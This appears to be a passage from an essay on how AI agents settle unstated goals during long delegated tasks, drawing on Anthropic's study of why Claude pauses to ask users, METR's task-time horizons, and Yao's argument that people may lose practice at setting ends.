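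Claude stopped itself most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), and to get approval before acting (11%). Some of the choices may have concerned what the user wanted, and others may have been purely technical, so the share of stops that concerned ends could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half or more.

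People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and they changed the requirements in only 5%. But people can also wait until the agent finishes and then ask for something different, so we can't conclude from the 5% figure that they seldom revise their ends while working with an agent.

Anthropic warns against reading too much into the result, because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features of the product may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and nearly all the work was software engineering. The study can't measure how often Claude should have asked a question but didn't, since a session in which Claude chose a reading without noticing the alternatives looks just like one in which the request was clear.

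A better test would use requests with known gaps. Researchers could take 100 requests like the council's, have the people who wrote them privately list the readings they would accept, and add 100 similar requests with the gaps filled in. They could then count how often a system failed to ask when it should have and how often it asked when it didn't need to. Both counts are needed because a system that asked about everything would never miss a gap, but people would soon stop answering it.

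### More choices between reviews

Developers already encourage people to delegate open-ended tasks. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes someone asking an agent to "help plan my wedding", and the agent researching venues, comparing prices and drafting timelines and budgets on its own. An agent that budgets £6,000 for the meal and £200 for music has already partly decided what kind of wedding it will be. If it also chose the menu and the seating plan before anyone reviewed its work, it would have made many more such decisions.

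The tasks that AI systems can complete without help have become much longer. The research organisation METR measures this by a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's study cites METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

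To see why the length of a task matters, suppose a system has to settle some detail of the end once for every half-hour of human work it replaces, and settles each one as the principal would have 95% of the time. A 5-hour task then contains 10 such choices, and the chance that the principal would agree with all of them is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. For a 16-hour task, with 32 choices, the chance is 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%. These numbers are invented, and the chances would be higher if a system that understands a principal once is likely to understand her again. Even so, a system that is nearly always right about small things can produce a large piece of work that isn't quite what the principal wanted.

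The choices also build on one another. If the system decides early on that fairness means equal hours per rider, it will collect figures on riders, design routes for riders and judge the timetable by how well it serves them. The finished plan will be consistent, so a reviewer may not notice the first choice. If she does notice, changing it will mean redoing most of the plan, and she may accept it for that reason. Answering a question about fairness at the start would have taken her much less work.

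METR's figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, in tests where no human takes part and nothing real depends on the outcome, so they do not show how long systems work without supervision in practice. Since METR can classify each attempt as a success or a failure, somebody must already have decided what counts as success, which nobody has done for the wedding.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic thinks people still give its models less freedom than the models can handle, so people could let them work longer between reviews even if the models did not improve.

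People also seem to check complex work less. In other companies' uses of Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. It also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but undoing an action may not undo its effects. For example, the council could restore an evening bus by changing one file, but someone who needed that bus might already have turned down a night shift.

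### Losing practice at setting ends

If a system regularly supplies good specifications, the people who approve them may get worse at making their own. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls the ability at risk "end-setting", which includes stating and revising goals, noticing when a measure has replaced the purpose it was meant to serve, and asking whether an institution has defined its problem correctly. Yao distinguishes losing this ability from ordinary loss of skill. People lose little when they stop doing long division, but a councillor who can't say what the buses are for can't tell whether the system has answered the right question.

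Yao thinks the loss would be easy to miss because the work would seem to improve. The council would get clearer reports and better timetables, so it would delegate more and discuss its aims less. It would discover the problem only when it had to explain or overrule a decision, and by then its members might not have done either for years.

Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It also assumes an AI system that perfectly executes the goals people have specified and has no authority over purposes. If the critics of instrumentalism are right, this assumption hides part of the danger, because nobody could carry out "divide the hours fairly" without first making it more definite. A system that seemed only to carry out the council's goals would therefore be setting some of them. The councillors might get out of practice at setting ends while believing that they still did it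 every week.

Ready-made proposals may not always make people worse at setting ends, however. Many people can't say what they want until they have something to object to, as the couple found with the open kitchen. A councillor who would never have thought of counting residents without a car might argue very well about it after seeing the table. People also weren't especially good at setting ends before AI systems arrived, since the students choosing business schools left out more than half of what mattered to them. The effect probably depends on whether people argue with the proposals or just accept them.

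Anthropic's constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is less reliable when people rely on an AI system to decide on ends, because they need their own ability to judge ends when they reflect on whether to rely on it. For example, a council that had stopped asking what its buses were for might not see that as a problem.

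Yao's standard applies to institutions as well as individuals, and not everyone has to keep every ability. Citizens can leave lawmaking to representatives without becoming powerless, as long as enough of them can still criticise the laws and replace the people who make them. A council could leave its timetables to a system if some councillors, officials and residents could still argue about what the timetables are for. They could keep in practice by writing down what they think a fair division would be before seeing the system's proposals. This would be slower than using the system alone, and their work would probably be less thorough than the system's, so a council short of time would be tempted to skip it.
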